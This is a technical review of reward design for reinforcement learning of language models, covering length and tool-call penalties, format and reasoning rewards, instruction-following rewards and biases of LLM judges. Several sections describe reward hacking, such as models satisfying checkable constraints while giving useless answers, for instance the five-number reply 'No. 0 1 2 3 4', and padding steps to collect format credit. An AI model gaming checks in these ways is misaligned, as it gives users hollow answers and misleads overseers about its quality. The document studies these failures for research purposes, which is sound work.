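Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small maths model, for 100 steps. Average length on MATH-500 dropped from 2,326 tokens to 646, and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On a mix of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, length dropped from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But these tests cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, which puts the original model at a disadvantage because it often hadn't finished its AIME answers by then. The trained model spent 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. Use of words associated with checking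 and backtracking fell by more than 60%, somewhat more than total length did.

The size of β is puzzling. It was 0.0000001, so 10,000 tokens reduced the reward by at most a thousandth of the value of a correct answer, which should hardly affect behaviour. The likely explanation is again GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group succeeds, β and s both cancel. When some fail, the penalty is too small to matter. If so, the adaptation to difficulty comes mostly from this difference between groups rather than from the formula's sliding scale. One of the paper's tests fits this explanation. On another 1.5-billion-parameter model, making β ten times smaller lengthened answers by only 9% to 57%.

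By the same reasoning, if every rollout fails, the floor of 1/K leaves a small penalty, which normalisation enlarges into strong pressure to fail quickly. Arora and Zanette's reward avoids this because all wrong answers receive zero. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with that reward used 4.57 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, so most of the adaptation to difficulty is possible without measuring it.

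SWAP varies the length penalty across the steps of an answer. A correct answer is penalised only for length beyond the median of the correct answers in its group, so a 6,000-token answer incurs a total penalty of 0.5 when the median is 4,000. Wrong answers receive no length penalty. After each step, the training software measures the probability the model assigns to the known right answer. Most of the penalty falls on steps that don't raise this probability.

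In the earlier table, this redistribution produced the same average accuracy as an even penalty on excess length, with 25% fewer tokens. Average accuracy was 49.1% when every step was penalized and 53.4% with the even penalty on excess length. Exempting answers of ordinary length may therefore protect accuracy more than choosing which steps to penalize, although the run that penalized every step also applied more pressure overall. SWAP scored 2.1 points lower than the even penalty on AIME 2025, possibly because a step that only confirms a correct result adds little to its probability, so SWAP treats checking as padding. SWAP also still requires choosing a weight, since accuracy on both AIME tests dropped sharply once the weight on the step signal passed about 0.4.

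*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the length penalty during training with a Lagrange multiplier, the method described earlier for enforcing a limit on an average. Here the limit is a target length that the developer chooses. Correct answers start with a reward of +1 and wrong ones with −1. The penalty applies only to length beyond the target, and no reward can go below −1. The penalty therefore can't lower the reward for a wrong answer, and a very long correct answer can at worst receive the same reward as a wrong one.

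Li, Ma and colleagues compared this with a constant rate, set to the value at which the adjustable one started. The figures are averages over four competition tests:

| Model and target length | Before training | Constant rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
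| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

With the 4,000- and 12,000-token targets, adjusting the rate led to higher accuracy and shorter answers than keeping it constant. With the 8,000-token target, both versions lost more than five points and ended at almost the same length. With a multiplier, the developer doesn't have to guess a rate, but the target still determines how much the model's reasoning is reduced. Short-RL instead ties the penalty to accuracy. One version switches the penalty off if accuracy across the batch drops, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

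A multiplier also controls only the quantity it is applied to. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a model that could either write out a reasoning step or compress two or three steps into a single vector. They used a multiplier to keep the share of compressed positions near 73%. This halved reasoning length compared with a run that rewarded accuracy alone, with practically the same accuracy (77.1% and 77.3%). But three-step vectors fell from 45% of positions to 9% during this stage, while two-step vectors rose from 30% to 58%. The constraint counted compressed positions regardless of how many steps each held, so the model could largely satisfy it with two-step vectors.

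### Is the penalty or the optimiser to blame?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, reject the search for better penalties. These researchers, some of whom also developed GDPO, argue that accuracy losses come from poor optimisation. Their penalty is the crudest available: any answer over 4,000 tokens scores zero. They made three changes to the training:

- **Normalisation:** they divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch instead of within each group, because cutting answers off makes the rewards within a group noisy.
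- **Clipping:** they raise the cap on how much more likely one update can make a token. The old cap mostly affected rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.
- **Sampling:** they replace problems on which all 16 rollouts earn the same reward. Early in training, nearly half of all problems earned zero on every rollout.

The average length of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers across five maths tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy rose on all five, though on AIME 2024 it rose only from 55.4% to 55.6%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers shrank by 77%, and its AIME accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%.

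Other evidence also suggests that the optimiser matters. When Arora and Zanette kept their penalty and changed only the normalisation, accuracy fell sharply. Liu and colleagues also applied their recipe to other penalties, including LASER, which *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) defines as a bonus for correct answers below a target length. Models trained with LASER and this recipe were more accurate than the published models from the same family of penalties, at similar or shorter lengths.

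But the recipe didn't eliminate the trade-off between length and accuracy. When Liu and colleagues varied the penalty under it, no penalty produced both the shortest and the most accurate answers. When they trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to public training data that is too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down to 70%, to the original model, but the average answer then grew from 2,735 tokens to 3,237.

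The comparison with untrained models also makes the length limit look better than it should. Training on 40,000 competition problems can improve a model's maths while the limit makes it worse, and a net gain would hide that loss, as it did with SWAP's per-step penalty. Isolating the limit's effect would require a run with the same recipe but no limit.

Nohara and colleagues come closer to such a test. They based their setup on DAPO, the training method from which Liu and colleagues took the higher cap and the resampling, and strong penalties still lowered accuracy. Most of their runs normalised rewards within each group, so those runs don't rule out that batch normalisation would have helped. But they also tested Arora and Zanette's penalty with its original advantage formula, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and accuracy was again lower at short lengths. The evidence supports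 a narrower claim than the one in *DLER*: poor optimisation increases the accuracy lost to a length penalty, but some length limits lower accuracy even when the optimisation is good.

Published scores are a poor guide to which remedy is best. The SWAP, DLER and LEASH papers report accuracies of 26.7%, 29.8% and 31.4% on AIME 2024 for the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before their own training. After training, the figures were 33.9% with 4,915 tokens for SWAP, 34.4% with 3,551 for DLER and 30.4% with 6,779 for LEASH. The 0.5-point gap between SWAP and DLER after training is much smaller than the 3.1-point gap between their baselines.

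### Costs per tool call

Agents can also waste tool calls, such as web searches or program runs. A penalty per call works like a penalty per token, but agents usually make only a few calls, and the first is often the one that matters. If a model is right 60% of the time from memory and 90% after a search, the search is worth making when its penalty is below 0.3.

Reinforcement learning can increase or decrease tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, went from fewer than one working tool call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy improved. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which trains a model to use visual tools, the average fell from 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within about 300 training steps. *OpenThinkIMG* interprets this as learned selectivity. The average would also fall if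 the model were avoiding tools it needed, so interpreting the decline requires checking accuracy on questions that require a tool.

According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), many training methods for agents reward only the final answer and put a hard limit on the number of tool calls. A limit prevents runaway attempts but gives the agent no reason to make two calls instead of five. OTC, a 2025 method, combines correctness and the number of tool calls in one reward. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that OTC reduces redundant calls without losing accuracy.

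*Learning When Not to Act* warns, however, that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools. Suppose the model in the search example starts out writing poor queries, so that searching raises its accuracy only from 60% to 65%. A penalty of 0.1 per search then outweighs the gain of 0.05, and training makes searches rarer. With few searches left to learn from, the model may never reach the 90% accuracy at which the gain would easily exceed the penalty. A developer could avoid this by introducing the penalty later, as *Kimi k1.5* does with its length reward.

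GRPO can discourage useful lookups even when the penalty for them is tiny. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time from memory and 99% of the time after a lookup, with a penalty of 0.001 per lookup. The lookup is worthwhile because it raises the expected reward by about 0.09. If each group contains four answers from memory and four that use a lookup, all eight are correct in 63% of groups. In those groups, the answers from memory get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, however small the penalty. In most of the remaining groups an answer from memory fails, which favours the lookup, but less strongly. Averaged over all groups, the advantage is about 1 higher for answers from memory, so training discourages the lookup.

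A free allowance avoids this problem. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a budget B, based on the number of calls in a reference solution, and charges only for the excess:

cost = α · max(0, calls − B) / B

With B = 4 and α = 0.2, four calls incur no penalty and six incur a penalty of 0.1. Parallel calls count separately in both the budget and the total, so the budget allows for a task that needs three simultaneous lookups. The penalty offsets another term in the same reward, which rewards matching the reference calls and would otherwise encourage a model to try as many calls as possible. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead multiplies a small model's scores for choosing the right tools and arguments by a factor below one if it makes more calls than expected.

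*Synthesize and Reward* also includes tasks that need no tool. On these, a model earns 1 for making no calls and 0 for making any, so it can learn when to refrain without being penalised for useful calls on other tasks. Both the allowance and these tasks depend on knowing in advance how many calls a task requires. That is feasible for generated exercises with reference solutions, but much harder for open-ended work such as web research, where the number of searches needed depends on what the first ones return.

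## Training experiments on rewards for format and instructions

It is harder to score how well a model follows instructions than to count its tokens or tool calls. Short programs can check layout and some rules about content, such as a minimum number of words. But no simple program can tell whether a model checked every line of some code, so many training experiments reward only what a program can check.

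### Learning the format

Models often learn a layout early in training, even without a reward term for it. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a reward with no format term. The reward is 1 if the text between the answer tags matches the reference and 0 otherwise. With a suitable prompt, the base model used the right layout much of the time and soon learned to do so reliably. The correctness term was enough because a right answer outside the tags earned nothing.

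A format term has little effect on training once the model reliably follows the format. If each response has a 99% chance of being formatted correctly, all 16 rollouts in a group will be correct in about 85% of groups, and in those groups the format term cancels out of the advantages. Some formats are harder to learn. In the GDPO tool-calling test, a model trained with one variant of GRPO never learned the required format.

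Some designers lower the format weight as training proceeds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, train tool-using models with

R = (w_f·F + w_c·C + L) / 3

The format score F is 1 for a valid format and 0 otherwise. The correctness score C runs from 0 to 1, with half the credit for choosing the right functions and half for the arguments. The length score L also runs from 0 to 1 and is highest at a target length. During training, the format weight w_f falls from 3 to 2 and the correctness weight w_c rises from 2 to 3. Ignoring the length score, a call with a valid format but completely wrong content scores 1 point at the start and 0.67 at the end, out of a maximum total of 2.

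In a group where every call is valid, lowering w_f has no effect, because F cancels. Raising w_c still has an effect there, because correctness goes from twice the weight of length to three times. The paper's main technique is separate from this schedule and trains models to recover from failed calls. Its main reported gain, from 42.75% to 46.75% on a multi-turn test with an 8-billion-parameter model, is therefore not evidence for changing the weights.

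A strict format rule can do harm if it is introduced too early. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compares a reward for correctness alone with one that gives −1 to any response in the wrong format. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. The paper attributes this to weak models often breaking the format at first, so that the penalty also discourages correct reasoning. That explanation fits Llama better than Qwen-2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start but still did worse later in training.

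Later designs are less strict about format. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rewards Disagree* that training a base model on format and reasoning together was unstable, so they taught the format by ordinary fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning. Their format reward also gives half credit for the basic structure.

### Rewarding visible steps

A format term can also work directly against a step cost. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, train small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths with a reward worth up to 7.5 points:

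| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 4 if exact, 1.5 if within 10%, −0.5 if missing |
| Layout | Up to 1.5, with partial credit for each tag |
| Solution tags | Up to 1 |
| Calculation steps | 0.4 for one or two, 0.7 for three or four, 1 for more |

Expanding a two-step solution to five steps earns an extra 0.6 points, whether or not the problem needs the added steps. Padding the solution would still raise the total reward if a developer added a step cost of less than 0.2 points per step.

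The layout terms are large enough to change which answers score best. A correct answer without tags or visible steps earns 4.1 points, while an answer that is 8% off but has perfect layout and five steps earns 5.0.

All three training methods in the paper used this reward, so their results do not isolate the effect of the step bonus. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 84.6% of the test problems before training and between 84.6% and 84.8% at the end. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 65.2% to between 65.0% and 68.6%. (The paper lowers both starting scores by 1.5 points to allow for sensitivity to the prompt format.)

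### Format, accuracy and length together

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about videos using a reward with terms for correctness, format and length. The model first lists the events in the video, then reasons through named stages and finally answers. The reasoning must mention every stage to earn full format credit. The length reward is 1 up to 1,596 tokens and falls to 0 at 4,096. The text needed for full format credit can therefore lower the length reward.

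The table compares four ways of setting the weights, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. On Charades-TimeLens and ActivityNet-Captions, the model predicts the time interval of an event, and a prediction is correct if its intersection with the true interval is at least half of their union. VideoMME has multiple-choice questions. Each result is an average over three training runs, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

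| Weights | Charades | ActivityNet | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.2% (1,174) | 36.6% (3,386) | 62.5% (11,258) |
| Equal | 40.6% (846) | 41.0% (2,038) | 65.6% (4,388) |
| Format 1, accuracy 2, length 1 | 42.9% (931) | 44.0% (2,013) | 68.0% (4,310) |
| Adaptive length weight | 40.2% (556) | 42.2% (1,212) | 65.7% (3,806) |
| Set for each group (GRAB) | 43.4% (579) | 44.2% (1,231) | 67.7% (3,736) |

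Doubling the accuracy weight raised accuracy by two to three points and changed length by at most 10%. The adaptive method adjusts the length weight during training, treating it like a Lagrange multiplier. Li and colleagues chose the method's target length so that its responses would be about as long as GRAB's. At that length, GRAB was more accurate than the adaptive method on all nine measures in the paper.

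GRAB chooses new weights for every group of rollouts. It first standardises each reward within the group, then finds the weights α that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise

Σ α_j · α_k · c_jk

where c_jk is the correlation between rewards j and k in that group, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each reward with itself. This is a minimum-norm rule, because it makes the combined scores as small as possible overall. Rewards that rise and fall together share their weight, while a reward that moves against the others gets more. GRAB then applies the weights to the unstandardised differences from the group mean and normalises the total as GRPO does.

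Suppose the format and accuracy rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.5 with the length reward. The length reward is higher for shorter responses, so accurate, well-formatted responses tend to be longer. The rule gives format and accuracy 27% of the weight each and length 45%. If the rewards are standardised, the combined score then has a correlation of 0.43 with each of the three. With equal weights, its correlation would be 0.71 with format and accuracy and zero with the length reward, so training on this group would favour neither shorter nor longer responses.

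GRAB looks for an update that improves every reward, but it has no setting that makes correctness count more than brevity. In groups where all three rewards varied, the average weights were 0.15 on format, 0.39 on accuracy and 0.46 on length. When only two rewards vary, each gets half the weight. So if every rollout in a group has the right format, GRAB produces the same advantages as GRPO with equal weights. GRAB's gains over equal weights must therefore begin in groups where format still varied.

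Li and colleagues also tried other fixed weights on Charades:

| Format, accuracy, length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| GRAB | 43.4% | 579 |

GRAB beat the best fixed setting by half a point, which is not much more than the standard deviation of about 0.3 between training runs. Its 38% reduction in tokens is much less likely to be noise. However, the sweep tested no length weights between 1 and 4, and a setting such as 1, 2, 2 might have come closer to GRAB. A run with fixed weights of 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46 would show whether GRAB benefits from adjusting the weights for each group or just from putting little weight on format.

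The elaborate layout itself seems to have helped, since a version trained without the list of events reached only 37.0% on Charades. A strict format does not necessarily limit a small model's performance if the model learns the format before reinforcement learning begins.

### Adding or gating credit for reasoning

A list of reference steps lets training software score reasoning more closely. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, introduce CRYSTAL, a benchmark with such lists for questions about images, and use similar lists in training. Their step score F runs from 0 to 1. It falls if the model leaves out reference steps or adds steps that match none of them, so unlike a simple count of steps, it does not reward padding.

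They compared a reward that adds separate terms for format, accuracy and reasoning with their own, which depends on the answer:

- **Correct answer:** 0.65 + 0.35·F
- **Wrong answer:** 0.105·F

Barrios and Jin call this reward multiplicative, but it is closer to a partial gate, since a wrong answer keeps 30% of the credit for its steps. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Reward | Accuracy | Step score | Reference steps covered |
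|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.9% | 0.480 | 35% |
| Format and accuracy only | 44.3% | 0.429 | 31% |
| Reasoning term added | 44.9% | 0.426 | 28% |
| Partial gate | 41.4% | 0.633 | 49% |
| Partial gate, introduced in stages | 47.5% | 0.633 | 49% |

Adding the reasoning term made almost no difference. The partial gate improved the reasoning, but accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with the added terms. Only the staged version did better on both reasoning and accuracy. It began with rewards for format and accuracy alone, then switched to the gated reward at a lower learning rate, starting with problems that need few steps.

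The formula is unlikely to explain all of this. At the same weight of 0.35, an added term would reward better steps as much as a gated term when the answer is correct, and more when it is wrong. Both gated runs also used PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of updates for different goals. Both ungated runs broke down numerically by step 1,500, while the gated runs continued for 2,800 steps.

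Barrios and Jin also varied the two weights in the gated reward. Changing them from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.20 and 0.80 lowered accuracy on held-out problems from 82.7% to 74.8%, while the step score stayed about the same. With the second pair of weights, a wrong answer with perfect steps earns 0.24 and a correct answer with no matching steps earns 0.20.

### When checkable instructions count too much

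Rewarding a model for following instructions that a program can check makes it better at following such instructions, but can lower the general quality of its responses. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench, a test with 58 kinds of constraint that were new to the models, such as writing two statements for every question. They then trained models on other constraints, rewarding each one that a response met. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

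In one example, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model highlighted the keywords over and over and never solved the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried adding a reward model trained on human preferences. For responses that met at least one constraint, they added 1 to the reward if the preference score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. If each constraint is worth one point, passing the threshold raises the reward as much as meeting one and a half more constraints. A response that misses the threshold but meets three constraints gets 2.5, while one that passes it but meets only one constraint gets 2. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30. This run also used half as many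 rollouts per prompt, so the comparison is not exact.

The problem persists in newer models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that current leading models with higher IFBench scores tend to give worse answers to the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one question scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.

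They also trained three models to meet constraints, two of them both with and without thinking. Averaged over the five settings, the share of IFBench prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality of answers to the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training, so the difficulty of the constraints does not fully explain the drop.

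Their remedy, CALIF, uses the probability that the original model assigns to a response, given the request without its constraints. Two responses from the original model set the acceptable range: one written with the constraints and one without. A response in this range earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. Below the range it keeps only the reward for constraints, and above it the whole reward is zero. The upper limit is necessary because very predictable text, such as a repeated phrase, also has a high probability. The results for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking show what happens if the bonus simply rises with probability:

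| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and a bonus that rises with probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but lost about two-thirds of the gain in constraints met. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model did worse, because at the setting that preserved quality, the model met constraints on only 23.0% of prompts. On three broader tests of instruction following, CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on constraints alone beat them in only 14.

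The size of the bonus mattered little. CALIF preserved quality at every value Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify even a tiny bonus.

### Whether reasoning weakens obedience

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), which introduced the MathIF benchmark, reports that training models to reason often makes them worse at following users' constraints, whether the training uses examples or reinforcement learning. Longer chains of thought often have the same effect. One plausible cause is that a reward for correctness alone gives instruction following a weight of zero, so a model can get worse at it without losing any reward.

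Results from training that does reward instruction following fit this explanation. In the 2026 POLPO experiments described earlier, a model that reasoned before answering improved greatly on MathIF. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models to reason before answering and rewarded them for meeting constraints. These models did better on IFBench than versions that had already been instruction-trained. The scores were 53.7% against 45.9% for Qwen2.5, and 46.6% against 44.6% for OLMo 2.

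Thinking does not in itself seem to harm instruction following. Yoon and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on three benchmarks with thinking switched on and off. Before any further training, thinking improved all 18 scores. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model's overall pass rate on AdvancedIF was 41.1% with thinking and 30.9% without. Training on constraints alone then improved nine of the 18 scores with thinking but only three without. Because each model answered in both modes, the comparison cannot show whether its original reasoning training had made it worse at following instructions.

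### Instructions that take many steps

Some instructions conflict with a step cost. Suppose a model is told to check each line of a 50-line program, and each line takes one step. Under the first section's invented weights of 0.3 for compliance and 0.01 per step, the model loses 0.50 in step costs and gains 0.30 for complying. Skipping the check therefore earns more, unless checking catches enough mistakes to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

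Partial credit does not solve the problem. If the instruction score is the share of lines checked, checking a line of the 50-line program adds 0.006 to the reward, but the step cost subtracts 0.01, so the reward is highest if the model checks none. In a 20-line program, checking a line adds 0.015, so the reward is highest if the model checks them all. The model would learn to follow the instruction on short programs and ignore it on long ones, where mistakes are probably more common.

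Comparing lengths within a group does not remove the conflict either. Suppose that, under Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.4, half of the correct responses do the requested check and half skip it. If those that do the check are one standard deviation longer than average and those that skip it are one standard deviation shorter, their rewards are 0.71 and 0.89 respectively. The instruction term must add more than 0.18 for the responses that do the check to receive the higher reward.

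Minimum lengths conflict with a step cost in the same way. The 972 words that the flower shop prompt required come to roughly 1,300 tokens. At the rate of 0.005 per token that Xie and colleagues tried, the penalty would be about six and a half times the value of a correct answer. Other constraints can shorten responses, as a step cost does. In Yoon and colleagues' test, training on constraints alone cut the average response from 485 tokens to 152 without a length penalty, probably because a short response has fewer chances to break a rule. Adding a step cost would further encourage responses like the five-number answer.

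A developer could allow each prompt a number of unpenalised steps based on the work it asks for, much like the allowance for tool calls in *Synthesize and Reward*. With 50 unpenalised steps, the model in the example would lose no reward by checking all 50 lines. It could still skip the check and use those steps for something else, so the reward also needs an instruction term that detects whether the model did the check. A parser that only looks for a comment on each line would give full credit to a model that wrote "no errors" 50 times without checking.

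## Tests of language models as judges of several criteria

Instructions that a parser can't check need an LLM judge. If the judge's rubric lists several criteria, the judge can score each one separately, and a formula then adds the scores with fixed weights to produce the reward. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall score as the reward, which leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge.

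### Separate scores or one overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs as training rewards, calling them explicit and implicit aggregation. A language model wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the explicit design, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the response met each criterion, and the labels carried weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. In the implicit design, the same model was given the criteria with their labels and rated the whole response from 1 to 10.

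Models trained on the overall rating performed best. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. One reason may be that four optional criteria are together worth 1.2, so an answer that misses an essential point can more than make up the loss with four minor details. The rubric helped even when the judge gave only one score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, a model trained on overall ratings scored 35.9% if the judge had a rubric and 23.9% if it didn't.

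*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of adding verdicts together to form a reward. It trains Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, keeping the wording of every criterion fixed and changing only how the verdicts are turned into a reward. It measures coverage with detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness with separate criteria from doctors, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

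| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate verdicts, weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, the model covered more of the rubric, but its appropriateness fell by more than half. The overall score avoided 38% of that loss and led to better coverage.

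These training results don't prove that overall scores are more accurate, and direct tests of accuracy have mixed results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judging an answer as a whole with splitting it into claims and checking each one. On one set of questions, all four judges were 7 to 16 points more accurate when they judged the whole answer, mainly because they handled partly supported answers better. On another set, splitting the answer was at least as accurate for every judge. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), fine-grained judging was consistently better at detecting research agents' failures.

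*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For an essay task with a complicated scoring guide, most prompts that split up the guide matched human graders better than a single overall prompt did. For two tasks with simpler guides, the overall prompt matched them better than most of the split ones.

In a third design, one of the judging modes in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judge receives the whole rubric but still gives a verdict on each criterion. This takes fewer calls than judging each criterion alone, and the developer still controls the weights.

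Those weights may not match how much each criterion actually counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose score for a criterion is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They define a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion with twice the gain has twice the influence at the same weight, much as a term's spread affects its effective weight under GRPO. For a Mistral-7B judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. At equal weights, a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above average therefore counted about two and a half times as much as one with a gain one standard deviation below.

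When Fan and colleagues then used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their noise. A low gain may therefore usefully reduce the influence of criteria that the judge can't assess well. They recommend leaving the gains unequal but clipping extreme scores, so that no single criterion can dominate the total.

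### A preference for longer answers

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to favour longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality, and sometimes favoured long answers that were wrong. In a composite reward, this preference works against a step cost.

Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 10 and adds 0.1 for every 100 extra tokens, whatever they contain, while the reward subtracts 0.001 per token. The penalty for padding then cancels the gain in rating, so a model could stretch a 500-token answer to 1,500 tokens without losing any reward. The developer might not notice, because a bias of one point per 1,000 tokens is hard to see in individual ratings.

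If the developer then doubles the weight on the judge's rating to make quality count for more, the bias also doubles, and every 1,000 tokens of padding add a net point to the reward. Doubling the penalty rate as well restores a net penalty of 0.001 per token, but only for answers whose rating can still rise. An answer already rated 10 gains nothing from padding, so it loses the full 0.002 per token, twice the intended penalty.

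The size of this bias varies widely between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that separates length from quality. In one set of pairs, the longer answer added only filler, and in the other it was more complete. Three of the five judges favoured the filler, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. These four judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the other pairs, so even those that favoured filler could identify a more complete answer.

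*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller effects. All 21 judges in its test had a length bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The paper warns against generalising this result because it comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. The two sets of figures also come from different measures, so their sizes aren't comparable.

Some trained reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers to school maths problems, with one answer in each pair much wordier than the other. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the right answer was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. For a newer model based on Llama, the figures were 56% and 81%. Adding a step cost to the newer model's scores would strengthen its existing bias towards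 concise answers.

Asking the judge to assess length as a separate criterion may not help. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test in which recall was 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, so most of the wordy responses went undetected.

### Spill-over between criteria

When people grade several qualities, a good impression of one often raises their scores on the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. A halo effect in a judge changes the effective weights of a composite reward. Suppose a rubric has a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.2 on style. If each extra point for style also raises the judge's correctness score by 0.3, the effective weight of style is 0.5.

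*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that LLM judges tend to give similar scores on every criterion, even when a response is objectively weaker on some. The problem was worst for creative writing, where the judges applied a broad rubric, and milder for role-playing, where they scored each criterion independently. Independent scoring takes more compute because the judge has to read the response repeatedly.

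The evidence is less clear on whether LLM judges show more halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 audit of essay scoring, measured halo as how closely the scores for different criteria still moved together after a statistical model had allowed for the real quality of the essays. Under a test fixed in advance, the judges would count as having more halo than people if they exceeded the human baseline of 0.148 by more than 0.10. On average they exceeded it by 0.116, though only five of the 12 judges met the test individually.

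The result reversed when the statistical model included both human and machine scores. On one set of essays, the median judge then scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. The audit concludes that studies with different calibrations can't be compared, and that this also applies to its own planned comparison.

### Repeated scores, wording and order

Judges also return some scores much more often than others. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the most frequent scores differed between judges, and that each judge's remained when the scoring prompt changed. Bunched scores produce ties, which leave GRPO fewer differences in reward to learn from.

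Fan and colleagues measured how much information is lost in the extreme case, where every score becomes a yes or a no. Under their strict measure, a group of responses passes only if every response that meets more criteria gets a higher reward than any that meets fewer. With the Mistral judge's original scores, 75.3% of groups passed on one dataset and 14.9% on a harder one. With yes-or-no scores, these rates fell to 31.4% and 2.3%, largely because many responses tied.

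Superficial changes to the prompt can also move scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes replacing the usual score labels with Roman numerals. GPT-4o's scores usually agreed better with the reference scores with the numerals, while those of DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models generally agreed less. A prompt tuned for one judge therefore may not suit another.

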